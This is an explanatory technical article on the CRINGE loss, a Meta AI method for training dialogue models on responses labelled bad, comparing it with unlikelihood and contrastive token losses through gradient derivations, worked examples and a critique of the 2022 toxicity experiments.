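# The CRINGE loss and its pairwise and iterative variants

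## Training on examples of what a model should not say

The CRINGE loss is a method for training a language model on responses that people, or a program standing in for them, have marked as bad. It supplements ordinary language-model training, which uses only text that the model should imitate. *The Cringe Loss* (2022), by Adolphs, Gao and colleagues at Meta AI, introduced the method, whose name abbreviates ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration. In 2023 Meta researchers used it to retrain BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot, on its users' ratings, and that December they extended it to judgements about which of two responses is better.

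### What good text can and cannot teach

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the text so far is "I do not like running. I" and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

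| Next token | Logit | e to that power | Probability | Cross-entropy loss if this token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prefer | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | 0.44 |
| love | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | 1.44 |
| despise | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | 2.44 |
| seven | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 3.44 |

If the training text continues "I prefer swimming", then "prefer" is the correct token. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct token's probability. Here the loss is 0.44. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss over many positions. At each position, it raises the logit of the correct token and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability.

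If a speaker has just said that she dislikes running, "I love running" contradicts that, while "I despise running" is a good continuation. The loss does not distinguish between "love" and "despise" on this basis. It lowers both logits because neither token is the recorded one, and it lowers the logit of "love" further only because "love" started out more probable. Adding more good text does not solve this directly. That text may contain no contradictory replies, but it also leaves out countless acceptable replies that nobody happened to write.

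Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, found that a dialogue model with ordinary training tended to favor contradictory replies over acceptable ones. They measured the model's perplexity on different replies (perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy per token, so a lower figure means that the model assigns the text a higher probability per token). Replies that contradicted the previous statement had an average perplexity of 12.5, while neutral replies, which were acceptable, had 36.7. When the researchers paired a neutral reply with a contradictory one, the model gave the neutral reply the lower perplexity only 18% of the time. They suspected that this was because a contradiction tends to reuse most of the words of the statement it contradicts, and the model could not detect that the result was incoherent.

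### Labels for bad responses

Training a model on what it should not say requires responses that have been judged. Binary feedback labels a single response as good or bad. Every token in a response labelled bad is a negative token, which training should make less likely at that position.

Such labels have several sources. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, have marked replies as toxic, contradictory or unhelpful. Users can also label replies as they chat. BlenderBot 3 ran on a public website from August 2022, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside its messages, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes how a user who pressed thumbs down could also give a reason. Most users did not rate anything. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users of the largest version liked 4.0% of its turns and disliked about 3%. Crowdworkers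 who checked ratings from a smaller version agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes, so a fair share of the raw ratings would mislead a model trained on them. Finally, researchers can train a classifier on the human labels and use it to label as many further responses as they like, though any errors it makes will end up in the new labels.

Pairwise preferences differ from binary feedback in that annotators see two or more responses to the same prompt and pick or rank the better ones. Both responses in a pair may therefore be good, or both bad. Adolphs and colleagues used only binary feedback. Pairs are the usual source of training data for PPO and DPO, which are relevant to the later, pairwise version of the loss.

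### Methods that change how the model writes

Before 2022, a common way to use negative labels was to train a classifier on them and leave the language model unchanged. In reranking, the model generates several candidate replies and the classifier picks the one with the best score, which helps only if at least one candidate is good.

Guided decoding applies the classifier earlier, while the model is still writing the reply. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses a classifier to predict, from a partial text, the probability that the finished text will have the desired property, and multiplies the model's next-token probabilities by that prediction. *Am I Me or You?* (2021) introduced PACER, which saves computation by rescoring only a few candidate tokens at a small share of positions, and then reranks the complete replies.

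DIRECTOR (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) generates and classifies text in a single network. A second output head estimates whether each possible next token is acceptable, and the model combines that estimate with the token's usual probability. In a test with toxic prompts, DIRECTOR took 0.32 seconds per reply, more than the plain model's 0.23 but much less than FUDGE's 2.0 or PACER's 3.7. But it requires a change to the architecture, which makes it awkward to apply to an existing model.

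Their tests also set the pattern for the CRINGE experiments by measuring success with two numbers. One is F1, which measures the word overlap between a generated response and a human's response to the same prompt. It is the harmonic mean of the share of generated words that appear in the human response and the share of the human's words that appear in the generated one. If the human wrote "I have two dogs" and the model writes "I have three cats", both shares are one half and F1 is 0.5, although the model got both the number and the animal wrong. A good reply in different words may score zero. F1 is therefore a rough check that a model still converses much as before, and typical values in these experiments are low, around 0.16.

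For the other number, researchers give the model toxic or otherwise difficult prompts and report the share of its replies that a classifier accepts. Neither number is very useful alone. A model that gave every prompt the same polite apology might satisfy a safety classifier completely, but F1 on ordinary conversation would expose the problem.

Arora and colleagues judged replies to toxic prompts with a classifier trained separately from the models under test. It accepted 90% of DIRECTOR's replies and 61% of the plain model's. When people rated replies to 150 sampled prompts, they found 107 of DIRECTOR's safe (71%) and 54 of the plain model's (36%). Both methods ranked DIRECTOR higher, but the classifier's acceptance rates were well above the human ones on this sample, so a score close to 100% from such a classifier may overstate a model's safety. *Am I Me or You?* warns that a classifier's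 score is also biased if the same classifier picked the replies, and uses human ratings for that reason.

### Penalising a token

The alternative to steering the model from outside is to put the negative labels into the training loss. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed the best-known way of doing so. For a negative token with probability p, the unlikelihood loss is

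−log(1 − p)

The loss is near zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches one. In the example above, "love" has a probability of 0.237, so marking it as a negative token gives a loss of 0.27. If its probability were 0.9, the loss would be 2.30. Training adds this loss, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the cross-entropy loss on good text.

The original target was repetition, because language models of that time tended to fall into loops when they always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding). Welleck and colleagues trained a model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found that 44% of the four-word sequences in its greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. They then treated every earlier word in the passage as a negative token, except where it was the correct next word, which reduced the figure to 28%. A second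 stage, in which the model wrote its own continuations during training and received a penalty for each word in a repeated phrase, reduced it to 6%. This required no human labels, since a program can find repeats.

Li and colleagues applied the idea to labelled responses by treating every token of a contradictory reply as a negative token. Average perplexity on contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, and the model ranked the neutral reply higher 78% of the time, up from 18%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The test contradictions came from the same dataset as the training ones, so the result does not show that the model would favour consistent replies in general. It does show that a modest penalty on bad examples can teach a model to rank neutral replies above contradictory ones, which training on good examples alone had mostly failed to do.

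Unlikelihood training gave worse results in *Am I Me or You?*, which tried to keep a model in character in a role-playing game by penalising tokens that made its reply sound like the other character. Human raters found a mistaken identity in 6.5% of the plain model's replies, and in 7.1% or 10.5% after unlikelihood training, depending on how many tokens were penalised. The paper's tentative explanation is that too many other tokens led to the same mistake and went unpenalised. The unlikelihood loss lowers one token's probability without specifying which tokens should gain it.

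### Ranking one token above another

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, made the destination explicit. Their starting point was a rearrangement of the cross-entropy loss. Write s for a logit; then minus the log probability of the correct token equals

log(1 + Σ exp(s_other − s_correct))

where the sum runs over all the other tokens in the vocabulary. Seen this way, cross-entropy is already a contrast between the correct token and everything else. The trouble is that "everything else" contains tens of thousands of harmless tokens, and the few that are likely to start a loop get no special attention.

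The contrastive token loss keeps the formula and shortens the sum:

log(1 + Σ exp(s_negative − s_correct))

Here the sum covers only the negative tokens, which are those recently used in the text, excluding the correct one. Suppose "love" had appeared a few words earlier in the running example. Its logit is 2 and that of "prefer" is 3, so the loss is log(1 + e^(2−3)), or 0.31. If the two logits were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. The logits of "despise" and "seven" do not affect it. The loss falls as the correct token's logit rises relative to the repeated token's. Jiang and colleagues add it to the ordinary cross-entropy loss so that the correct token's logit also stays above those of the rest of the vocabulary.

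The loss was tested by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 OpenAI model, on Wikitext-103, with the preceding 60 tokens as negatives. Each model then received 50 tokens of an article and continued it for 100 tokens. Rep-4 is the percentage of four-token sequences in the continuation that are repeats.

| Training loss | rep-4, greedy decoding | Perplexity, 512-token texts | Perplexity, 50-token texts |
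|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only (plain GPT-2) | 50.93% | 18.01 | 25.95 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 33.90% | 18.93 | 26.63 |
| Unlikelihood, token and sequence level | 14.42% | 18.88 | 27.41 |
| Contrastive token loss | 0.80% | 18.72 | 64.01 |
| Human text | 1.14% | – | – |

The difference from token-level unlikelihood, its closest relative, is very large. The comparison with the sequence-level version is less controlled, because Jiang and colleagues had to train that model at a lower learning rate. At a higher rate, it repeated itself less but produced ungrammatical strings. The last column of the table also shows a drawback, as perplexity on short texts more than doubled. Most of the reduction in repetition was also possible without a new loss. Plain GPT-2 had a rep-4 of only 1.73% when it drew its next token at random from the 50 most probable ones.

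The loss fixed the repetition it targeted, in a model that is small by today's standards, but it is doubtful that the text improved in other respects. After the researchers removed the heavily repetitive continuations, crowdworkers compared the rest. They preferred the contrastive model in 48% of cases and the sequence-level unlikelihood model in 43%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

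The formula requires s_correct, the logit of the correct token at the same position. In ordinary text, the correct token is always the word that comes next, but a response marked as bad doesn't provide one. In the bad reply "I love running" from the example, the label is enough to make "love" a negative token, though nothing in the data identifies "prefer" or "despise" as the correct token. Arora and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they saw no easy way to adapt the loss to sequences with general good and bad labels, and Adolphs and colleagues identified the need for a correct token as the obstacle.

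A negative example doesn't supply an alternative token to compare against, so the CRINGE loss samples one from the model's own most probable next tokens at that position, excluding the negative token. It then trains the model to score the negative token below the sampled one.

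## What the CRINGE loss does to a rejected token

The earlier bad reply was "I love running", from a speaker who had just said that she dislikes running. At the position of "love", the model's logits are 3 for "prefer", 2 for "love", 1 for "despise" and 0 for "seven". Adolphs and colleagues compute the loss on "love" as follows.

1. The model reads the prompt and the part of the bad reply before "love", and computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
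2. The algorithm sets "love" aside and keeps the k tokens with the highest logits among the rest. With k = 2, these are "prefer" and "despise".
3. A softmax over these k logits alone gives "prefer" a probability of 0.88 and "despise" 0.12. The algorithm draws one of them at random with these probabilities. This is the sampled positive token.
4. With s_neg for the logit of the negative token and s_pos for that of the sampled one, the loss is

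log(1 + exp(s_neg − s_pos))

If the sampled token is "prefer", the loss is log(1 + e^(2−3)), or 0.31. If it is "despise", which has a lower logit than "love", the loss is 1.31.

The formula is the contrastive token loss with a single negative token and the sampled token in place of the correct one. It also equals the cross-entropy loss over a vocabulary of two tokens, the negative one and the sampled one, where the sampled token is the right answer.

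Adolphs and colleagues give two interpretations of the procedure. In the first, the model serves as an approximate oracle that supplies the good token missing from the data. In the second, more modest interpretation, the loss keeps a known bad token below the tokens the model ranks highest.

The complete training loss is

cross-entropy loss + α × CRINGE loss

where α is an adjustable weight. Cross-entropy applies only to good responses and the CRINGE term only to bad ones, so the two never act on the same position of the same response. In Jiang and colleagues' work on repetition they did, but at a position in a bad response the contrast acts alone.

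Suitable values of α have varied widely. Adolphs and colleagues tried values between 0.5 and 5 in experiments on toxic and contradictory replies, and used 0.5 for dialogue with user feedback. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023), which extended the loss to pairwise preferences, used 0.005 to 0.01. Both papers set k to 5.

### The published code

The 2022 paper includes the whole loss as a short class in PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. The class takes the logits, the training text's token at each position, and a label for each position, 1 for good and 0 for bad. It computes both losses at every position and multiplies the one that doesn't apply by zero. Another mask removes padding, the filler tokens that bring all the responses in a batch to the same length.

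To set the negative token aside, the code always fetches the k + 1 highest logits. If the negative token is among them, the code subtracts 10^10 from its logit, which reduces its chance of selection to practically zero. If it is not, the code subtracts the same amount from the lowest of the k + 1 logits, so exactly k candidates remain in both cases.

These subtractions affect only which token is sampled. The loss uses the sampled token's original logit, and the code does not stop the gradient from reaching it. Training therefore raises the sampled token's logit as well as lowering the negative token's.

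The class defaults to k = 1, which removes the randomness because the loss always contrasts the negative token with the highest-ranked other token. With "love" as the negative token, "prefer" would be sampled every time, and "despise" would never gain anything, although it is just as good a continuation. A larger k spreads the gain over more alternatives but includes some that the model ranks lower.

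### The push on each logit

The gradient of a loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss increases as the logit increases. Training moves the logit in the direction opposite to the gradient, so a positive gradient pushes the logit down and a negative gradient pushes it up.

Write p_n for the probability of the negative token and p_pos for that of the sampled one. Differentiating the CRINGE loss with respect to the negative token's logit gives

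exp(s_neg) / (exp(s_neg) + exp(s_pos)) = p_n / (p_n + p_pos)

The two sides are equal because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. The gradients for the rejected token and the sampled token have the same size and opposite signs. No other logit appears in the loss, so the gradient for every other token is zero. In the running example, both gradients have size 0.27 if the sampled token is "prefer" and 0.73 if it is "despise".

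The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p_n), involves every logit, because p_n comes from a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Its derivative with respect to p_n is 1/(1 − p_n). Raising the negative token's own logit raises p_n at the rate p_n(1 − p_n), while raising the logit of another token j lowers p_n at the rate p_n p_j. Multiplying these together gives

- a downward push of p_n on the negative token
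- an upward push of p_n p_j / (1 − p_n) on every other token j

The upward pushes add up to p_n, so the total rise again equals the fall. The two losses differ in the size of the fall and in which tokens share the rise.

Because p_n + p_pos cannot exceed one, p_n / (p_n + p_pos) is at least p_n. At the same α, CRINGE therefore pushes the negative token down at least as hard as unlikelihood does, whichever token it samples. The two push equally hard only if the negative and sampled tokens hold all the probability. Comparing the methods at a single shared α would therefore not separate the effect of the loss's form from the effect of its strength. Adolphs and colleagues avoided this problem in their toxicity and contradiction tests by trying several values of α for each method, from 0.1 to 5 for unlikelihood.

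One further step makes the comparison exact. Let P be the total probability of the k candidates. The algorithm draws candidate i with probability p_i / P, so its average upward push is

(p_i / P) × p_n / (p_n + p_i)

Under unlikelihood, the same token gets a push of p_i p_n / (1 − p_n). CRINGE divides by P instead of 1 − p_n, which redistributes the share of the tokens outside the top k to those inside. It also divides by p_n + p_i, which makes the push larger when the negative token and the candidate together have little probability.

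### A worked example

This example is made up and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose the negative token has a probability of 0.6. Three alternatives, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and another 50 tokens share the remaining 0.05 equally. With k = 3, the token drawn is always A, B or C.

| Sampled token | Chance of being drawn | Push on the negative and sampled tokens |
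|---|---|---|
| A (0.2) | 0.571 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.750 |
| B (0.1) | 0.286 | 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 |
| C (0.05) | 0.143 | 0.6 / 0.65 = 0.923 |

The push is largest when the loss draws the least probable alternative, because that token's score is furthest below the negative token's, but this draw is also the rarest. Weighted by the probability of each draw, the downward push on the negative token averages 0.81, compared with 0.60 under unlikelihood.

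The next table shows the average change in each logit, and the resulting probabilities if every logit moved by exactly that amount.

| Token | Probability before | Logit change, CRINGE | Logit change, unlikelihood | Probability after, CRINGE | Probability after, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative token | 0.600 | −0.805 | −0.600 | 0.331 | 0.402 |
| A | 0.200 | +0.429 | +0.300 | 0.379 | 0.329 |
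| B | 0.100 | +0.245 | +0.150 | 0.158 | 0.142 |
| C | 0.050 | +0.132 | +0.075 | 0.070 | 0.066 |
| Other 50 tokens (combined probability, logit change for each) | 0.050 | 0 | +0.0015 | 0.062 | 0.061 |

CRINGE lowers the negative token further than unlikelihood does, and only CRINGE puts A ahead of it. However, much of the difference in this example is in the strength of the two losses, and unlikelihood with a larger α would have a similar effect.

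In the last row, the combined probability of the 50 unlikely tokens rises from 5% to 6.2% under CRINGE, slightly more than under unlikelihood, even though CRINGE doesn't raise their logits. Probabilities must add up to one, so when the negative token loses a large share, every token whose logit doesn't change gains some of it. For a fairer comparison, the unlikelihood step can be enlarged until the negative token also falls to 33%. The 50 tokens then end up with 6.3%, so in this example CRINGE protects against unlikely tokens hardly better than unlikelihood does.

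### Relative odds and absolute probability

The CRINGE loss pushes a rejected token down much harder than the unlikelihood loss does when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Suppose the negative token has a probability of 0.001 and the best alternatives have 0.002 each. This could happen when the reply is about to name a person or a city and hundreds of names would fit. The CRINGE push is 0.001 / 0.003, or 0.33, and the unlikelihood push is 0.001. The table compares this with other made-up cases.

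| Situation | p_n | p_pos | CRINGE push | Unlikelihood push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The negative token dominates | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| The most likely draw in the worked example | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Hundreds of tokens are about equally likely | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| The sampled token dominates | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

CRINGE and unlikelihood push almost equally hard in the first and last rows. In the third row, CRINGE pushes over 300 times as hard. This is because its push depends only on the odds between two tokens, here one to two, while unlikelihood's depends on the negative token's absolute probability.

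One argument for the stronger push is that a bad response may consist largely of tokens that were individually improbable, since any particular name or adjective has many alternatives. A penalty proportional to absolute probability would leave these tokens nearly unchanged and would fall mostly on the few tokens to which the model gave high probability.

On the other hand, the model would almost never have produced this token at this position anyway. A full step of 0.33 cuts its probability from 0.1% to about 0.07%, which barely changes what the model writes here, but the step also changes weights that affect the model's predictions everywhere else. And being twice as probable as the bad token, among hundreds of candidates, is weak evidence that a token is better. Only experiments can show whether the stronger push helps in practice.

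### Whether unlikelihood promotes poor tokens

The usual argument for a contrastive loss is about which tokens gain the probability that a rejected token loses. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* raises the concern that unlikelihood may raise the probability of low-quality or rare tokens when it lowers that of a bad one. Jiang and colleagues had argued in their work on repetition that unlikelihood raises the logits of irrelevant tokens and may even raise those of the negative tokens themselves.

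The second defect is real, but it occurs only when one position has several negative tokens. Each penalty lowers its own token's logit and raises all the others, including those of the other negatives. Suppose two negative tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The penalty on the first raises the second's logit by 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.30, while the second's own penalty lowers it by only 0.20, so it rises by 0.10 when it should fall. Welleck and colleagues treat several negatives as an average of single-negative losses, which is algebraically correct but makes this interference easy to overlook.

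This was a real problem in their setting, where every earlier word in a passage could be a negative token at once. It does not arise for labelled responses, because the only negative token at each position is the one the response contains, and unlikelihood always pushes a single negative token down. Li and colleagues applied unlikelihood in this way to contradictory replies, and the unlikelihood baseline in the CRINGE paper has the same form.

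Unlikelihood raises the logits of irrelevant tokens in proportion to their probability, so it widens the gap between common and rare tokens. In the worked example, each of the 50 unlikely tokens has a probability of 0.001 and its logit rises by 0.0015, while A's logit rises by 0.30. Among the tokens other than the negative one, the share of the 50 unlikely tokens falls from 12.5% to 10.2% under unlikelihood and to 9.2% under CRINGE.

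The complaint is also weaker for the repetition experiments because each position there had a correct token as well, and cross-entropy lowered every other token's logit by that token's probability. By Welleck and colleagues' gradient, an irrelevant token then rises on balance only if α p_n / (1 − p_n) exceeds one, which for α = 1 means the negative token's probability is above one half. A position in a bad response has no cross-entropy term to offset the rise, so the irrelevant tokens there always gain a little.

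Li and colleagues deliberately used unlikelihood to make rare words more common. They penalised words that the model used more often than people do, in proportion to the excess. This reduced the share of the most frequent words by 9 percentage points, to the human level, and raised that of rare words by 3 points, but slightly worsened perplexity and F1. People who compared conversations preferred the adjusted model to the original. Because the shift towards rarer words came from the choice of which words to penalise, and improved the conversations, it is little evidence that unlikelihood generally makes poor tokens more likely.

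The best evidence for the concern is the ungrammatical text that Jiang and colleagues got from sequence-level unlikelihood at a higher learning rate. That stage penalises one token per position, so interference between negatives at the same position can't be the direct cause. At the lower rate, which gave usable text, they plotted the model's probabilities and found that late in a passage the most probable token at every position was barely ahead of the rest. They attributed this to a penalty that works in one direction only. But the model had already trained for 48,500 steps with many negatives per position before the final 1,500 sequence-level steps, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two stages.

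A made-up case suggests a better criticism of unlikelihood, which is that it may fail to raise any particular token much, rather than that it promotes bad ones. Suppose the negative token has a probability of 0.1, five alternatives have 0.02 each, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.8. Under unlikelihood, those thousands receive 89% of the total upward push, but no single one of them gains noticeably. The five alternatives also gain little, as their logits rise by about 0.002 each. With k = 5, CRINGE raises each of those five logits by 0.17 on average.

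All of this describes the gradient at the logits, but an update to the network also changes the logits of other tokens. Jiang and colleagues write each logit as the product of a vector that represents the text so far and a vector that belongs to the token. All tokens share the first vector, so when training changes it to lower the logit of "love", the logits of tokens with similar vectors, perhaps "adore", will tend to fall as well. This can be useful because the model may learn to avoid a whole family of bad continuations.

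### The need for good alternatives

CRINGE raises the score of whichever token it samples, even though the data doesn't show whether that token is acceptable. Adolphs and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they assume the model is already good enough to offer reasonable candidates. They did not fully analyse how the method depends on model quality, but it improved results at both sizes they tried, about 400 million and 3 billion parameters.

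The assumption is most doubtful when the model often produces the behavior that training is meant to remove. If a model tends to answer insults with insults, and the negative token is a term of abuse, the next most probable tokens may also be terms of abuse. CRINGE would then lower the probability of one and raise that of another. The assumption is also more doubtful for later tokens in a bad reply, because a reply that has started as an insult has few natural continuations that are polite.

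Unlikelihood has a milder version of the same problem, because it also distributes the gain according to the model's own probabilities. If B in the worked example were another insult, it would receive 30% of the upward push under CRINGE, averaged over many draws, which is close to the 25% it would receive under unlikelihood. The two losses differ more in a single update, because CRINGE gives the whole push to one sampled token, and that token may be the insult.

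The top k can also be too narrow. A good token outside it is never sampled, so it can gain probability only as a side effect of other changes or through the good responses in the training data. Those responses can help if they show the model acceptable replies to similar prompts. Repeated training rounds can help too, because a classifier can label the model's new replies as bad if they contain the substitute insult.

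### Blame for every token

When a response is labeled as bad, the loss treats every token in it as a mistake. If the response is "I love running", the loss penalizes the opening "I", even though a good reply could equally well begin with it. Penalizing "running" makes more sense, because the model's top predictions after "I love" might include "swimming", and contrasting the two words teaches the model something useful about this speaker.

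The difficulty is clearer with a factual error. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Italy and the bad response is "The capital of Italy is Paris". After "The capital", the model might give "of" a probability of 0.97 and the sampled alternative 0.01, so CRINGE pushes down "of", a correct word, with a strength of 0.99. At the last position, if the model gives "Rome" 0.95 and "Paris" 0.01, and "Rome" is the sampled alternative, the push on "Paris" is only 0.01, about a hundredth of the push on "of". Unlikelihood has the same problem, with pushes of 0.97 and 0.01. These probabilities are plausible for a response that the model didn't write. If the model had written "Paris" itself, it would probably have given the word more than 1%, and the push on it would be larger.

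Good responses counteract the damage, because cross-entropy raises "of" whenever it occurs in one of them. How well this works depends on α. Take the simplest case, in which a harmless token and one alternative hold all the probability, and the token appears equally often in good and bad responses after the same text. Cross-entropy pushes it up by 1 − p and CRINGE pushes it down by αp. The two balance when

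p = 1 / (1 + α)

With α = 1, the model would end up giving the harmless token a probability of only 0.5, even though every good response contains it. The probability would be 0.67 with α = 0.5 and 0.99 with α = 0.01. Real contexts seldom match this example exactly, and most words have more than one competitor, but the calculation shows why a large α is risky when good and bad responses share much of their wording. Adolphs and colleagues found that removing one fault, such as contradictions, sometimes lowered F1 on other dialogue, and they suggest controlling this trade-off through α or the number of training rounds.

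Wrong labels make the problem worse, because the loss then penalises every token of a good response. The 2022 experiments assume that annotators label in good faith, but Adolphs and colleagues expect some users of public chatbots to give false feedback deliberately. Even honest ratings contain errors, as crowdworkers' checks of BlenderBot 3's ratings showed.

Finer labels would reduce the problem. An annotator could mark only "Paris" as bad and the rest of the sentence as good. The published code already reads a separate label for each position, so it could use finer labels unchanged. But people who press a thumbs-down button do not indicate which tokens are bad, and in the CRINGE experiments every token gets the label of the whole response.

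## First tests on toxic prompts and contradictions

Adolphs and colleagues first tested the CRINGE loss on two faults, toxic replies and contradictions. They tested two forms of it. In the first, the model trains once on responses that already have labels. In the second, it then trains again on data that includes its own replies, labelled by a classifier.

### Training in rounds

The procedure starts from a dataset of prompts and responses, each response labelled good or bad.

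1. Train the model on the dataset until it stops improving, using cross-entropy on the good responses and the CRINGE loss on the bad ones.
2. Have the model write new replies to the prompts in the original training data.
3. Label each new reply as good or bad. People could do this, but Adolphs and colleagues used a classifier trained on the original labels.
4. Add the new replies to the dataset and go back to step 1.

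They stopped after two rounds, so the model trained twice and wrote replies for training only once, in between.

The new replies labelled bad are mistakes that the model actually makes. The original bad responses came from people or other models, and may include text that this model would hardly ever write. The model learns to imitate the new replies labelled good through ordinary cross-entropy.

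The added replies probably include far more good ones than bad. After one round, the classifiers accepted about 95% of the model's replies to test prompts in both experiments. If the training prompts gave similar results, the CRINGE term would act on only about one in 20 of the new replies. The second round would then be mostly supervised fine-tuning (further training on good replies only), with a classifier choosing the replies. Fine-tuning on replies chosen this way could be combined with any loss.

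### The shared set-up

Both experiments, run in 2022, started from the 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot 1, a 2020 chatbot trained on Reddit data. The model is tiny by current standards and had little safety training, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of today's chatbots, and the comparison between training methods is more useful.

Adolphs and colleagues reused the evaluation that Arora and colleagues had designed for DIRECTOR. They scored responses to difficult prompts with a classifier and responses in ordinary conversation with F1. The ordinary conversations came from ConvAI2, for which pairs of crowdworkers received short invented profiles ("I have four children", for example) and chatted to get to know each other.

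F1 is an even weaker check on this dataset than its low values suggest. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, found that a program could beat every competing chatbot on F1 by always replying "i am you to do and your is like", a string of common words that scored 20.5% on the validation set. No model in the CRINGE experiments on toxicity and contradictions scored above 18.9%. The entry that won the human evaluation at ConvAI2 had an F1 of 17.8% on the test set, while the entry with the best F1, 19.5%, came second. A sharp fall in F1 would still be a warning sign, but a steady F1 is weak evidence that a model converses as well as before, and a difference of half a percentage point between two models means very little.

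For each method, the researchers tried several learning rates and several weights for the loss on bad responses, and compared the results on validation prompts. All the models they trained generated replies with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial replies at each step (here ten) and extends them. Each reply had to be at least 20 tokens long.

The figures for FUDGE, PACER and the reranker come from Arora and colleagues. Adolphs and colleagues trained the remaining models themselves, including two that had not appeared in the DIRECTOR paper:

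- "DIRECTOR shared" has no separate classifier head. It scales and shifts the language model's own logits to estimate whether each token is acceptable, which adds only two parameters to the model.
- The sigmoid model, adapted from a machine translation method called SCONES, drops the softmax. Each token gets its own probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) for a logit s, and these probabilities need not add up to one. Training pushes the probability of a good token towards one and that of a bad token towards zero. It also pushes all the unlabelled tokens towards zero, with a separate weight.

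### Replies to toxic prompts

People on Reddit often answer an insult with another insult, and a model trained on Reddit learns to do the same. The safety experiment was meant to stop the model from doing this. The training data were two sets of safety data for dialogue and the Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a collection of comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The test prompts were toxic Wikipedia comments.

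Arora and colleagues found that most of the safety examples in these data were single messages with no reply, so they used each of those messages as both the prompt and the response. Adolphs and colleagues followed their set-up. If they kept this step, most of the bad examples taught the model not to repeat a toxic comment to the person who wrote it, which is only loosely related to answering one politely. The second round would then have added labelled replies to toxic messages, which the original data mostly lacked.

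The table shows the test results. The Perspective column comes from a separate toxicity detector, discussed below.

| Method | Judged safe by the trained classifier | Judged safe by Perspective | F1 on ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | – | 15.4 |
| PACER | 73.1% | – | 15.5 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | – | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR shared | 94.4% | – | 16.2 |
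| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| Sigmoid | 94.7% | 97.0% | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The best comparison of the losses is between unlikelihood and one round of CRINGE, because both models had the same starting point and the same kind of training data. The classifier rejected 13.3% of the replies after unlikelihood training and 5.5% after CRINGE, with the same F1. This gap of 7.8 percentage points is large compared with its standard error, which would be about 1.3 points for a hypothetical 1,000 test prompts.

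It is less clear that the form of the loss explains the gap. The researchers tried α values only up to 5 for both methods. Unlikelihood pushes more weakly at the same α, so it might have needed a larger one to perform as well. But a larger α would also have increased the push on harmless tokens in bad responses, so it might not have worked.

DIRECTOR, its shared variant and the sigmoid model all came within one point of single-round CRINGE, although none of them contrasts a bad token with a sampled one. A model can therefore score about this well without the sampled positive token. DIRECTOR may do well because its classifier head, like CRINGE, can penalise a bad token strongly even when the language model gives that token little probability. No experiment in the paper isolates this property.

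The ranking of these four methods also depends on how well each one was tuned. Arora and colleagues reported 90.3% for DIRECTOR in their own paper, or 93.3% with an extra term in its training loss, while Adolphs and colleagues got 95.2% from their version of it. A difference of 0.7 points between two methods is hard to take seriously when versions of a single method differ by two to five points.

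Two-round CRINGE is well ahead of every other method on the trained classifier, but it is also the only one that had a second round. Unlikelihood could have had one too, since Welleck and colleagues had already applied it to a model's own text. Adolphs and colleagues also didn't try a second round that used only the accepted replies, without the CRINGE loss. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the last 5.4 points, which brought the score to 99.9%, came from the loss and how much came from the rest of the procedure.

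### One classifier as labeller and judge

Another problem with the 99.9% is that Adolphs and colleagues used the same classifier to label the replies for the second round of safety training and to score the final test, although the test prompts were new. Training therefore directly rewarded the model for writing whatever this classifier accepts, including any unsafe replies it wrongly accepts.

Suppose the model writes 1,000 replies between rounds and the classifier accepts 945 of them. In the DIRECTOR experiment, the classifier accepted 90% of replies and humans accepted 71%, so at least a fifth of the replies the classifier accepted were unsafe by human standards. If the same were true here, about 200 unsafe replies would enter the second round as good examples, and cross-entropy would make similar replies more likely. The classifier's score could still rise to almost 100%.

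This is only an illustration. The real number can't be calculated because nobody has published human ratings of the CRINGE replies, and the 2022 paper uses only automatic measures in both experiments. The second round might well have reduced unsafe replies by human standards too, but the 99.9% can't be read as the share of replies that people would consider safe.

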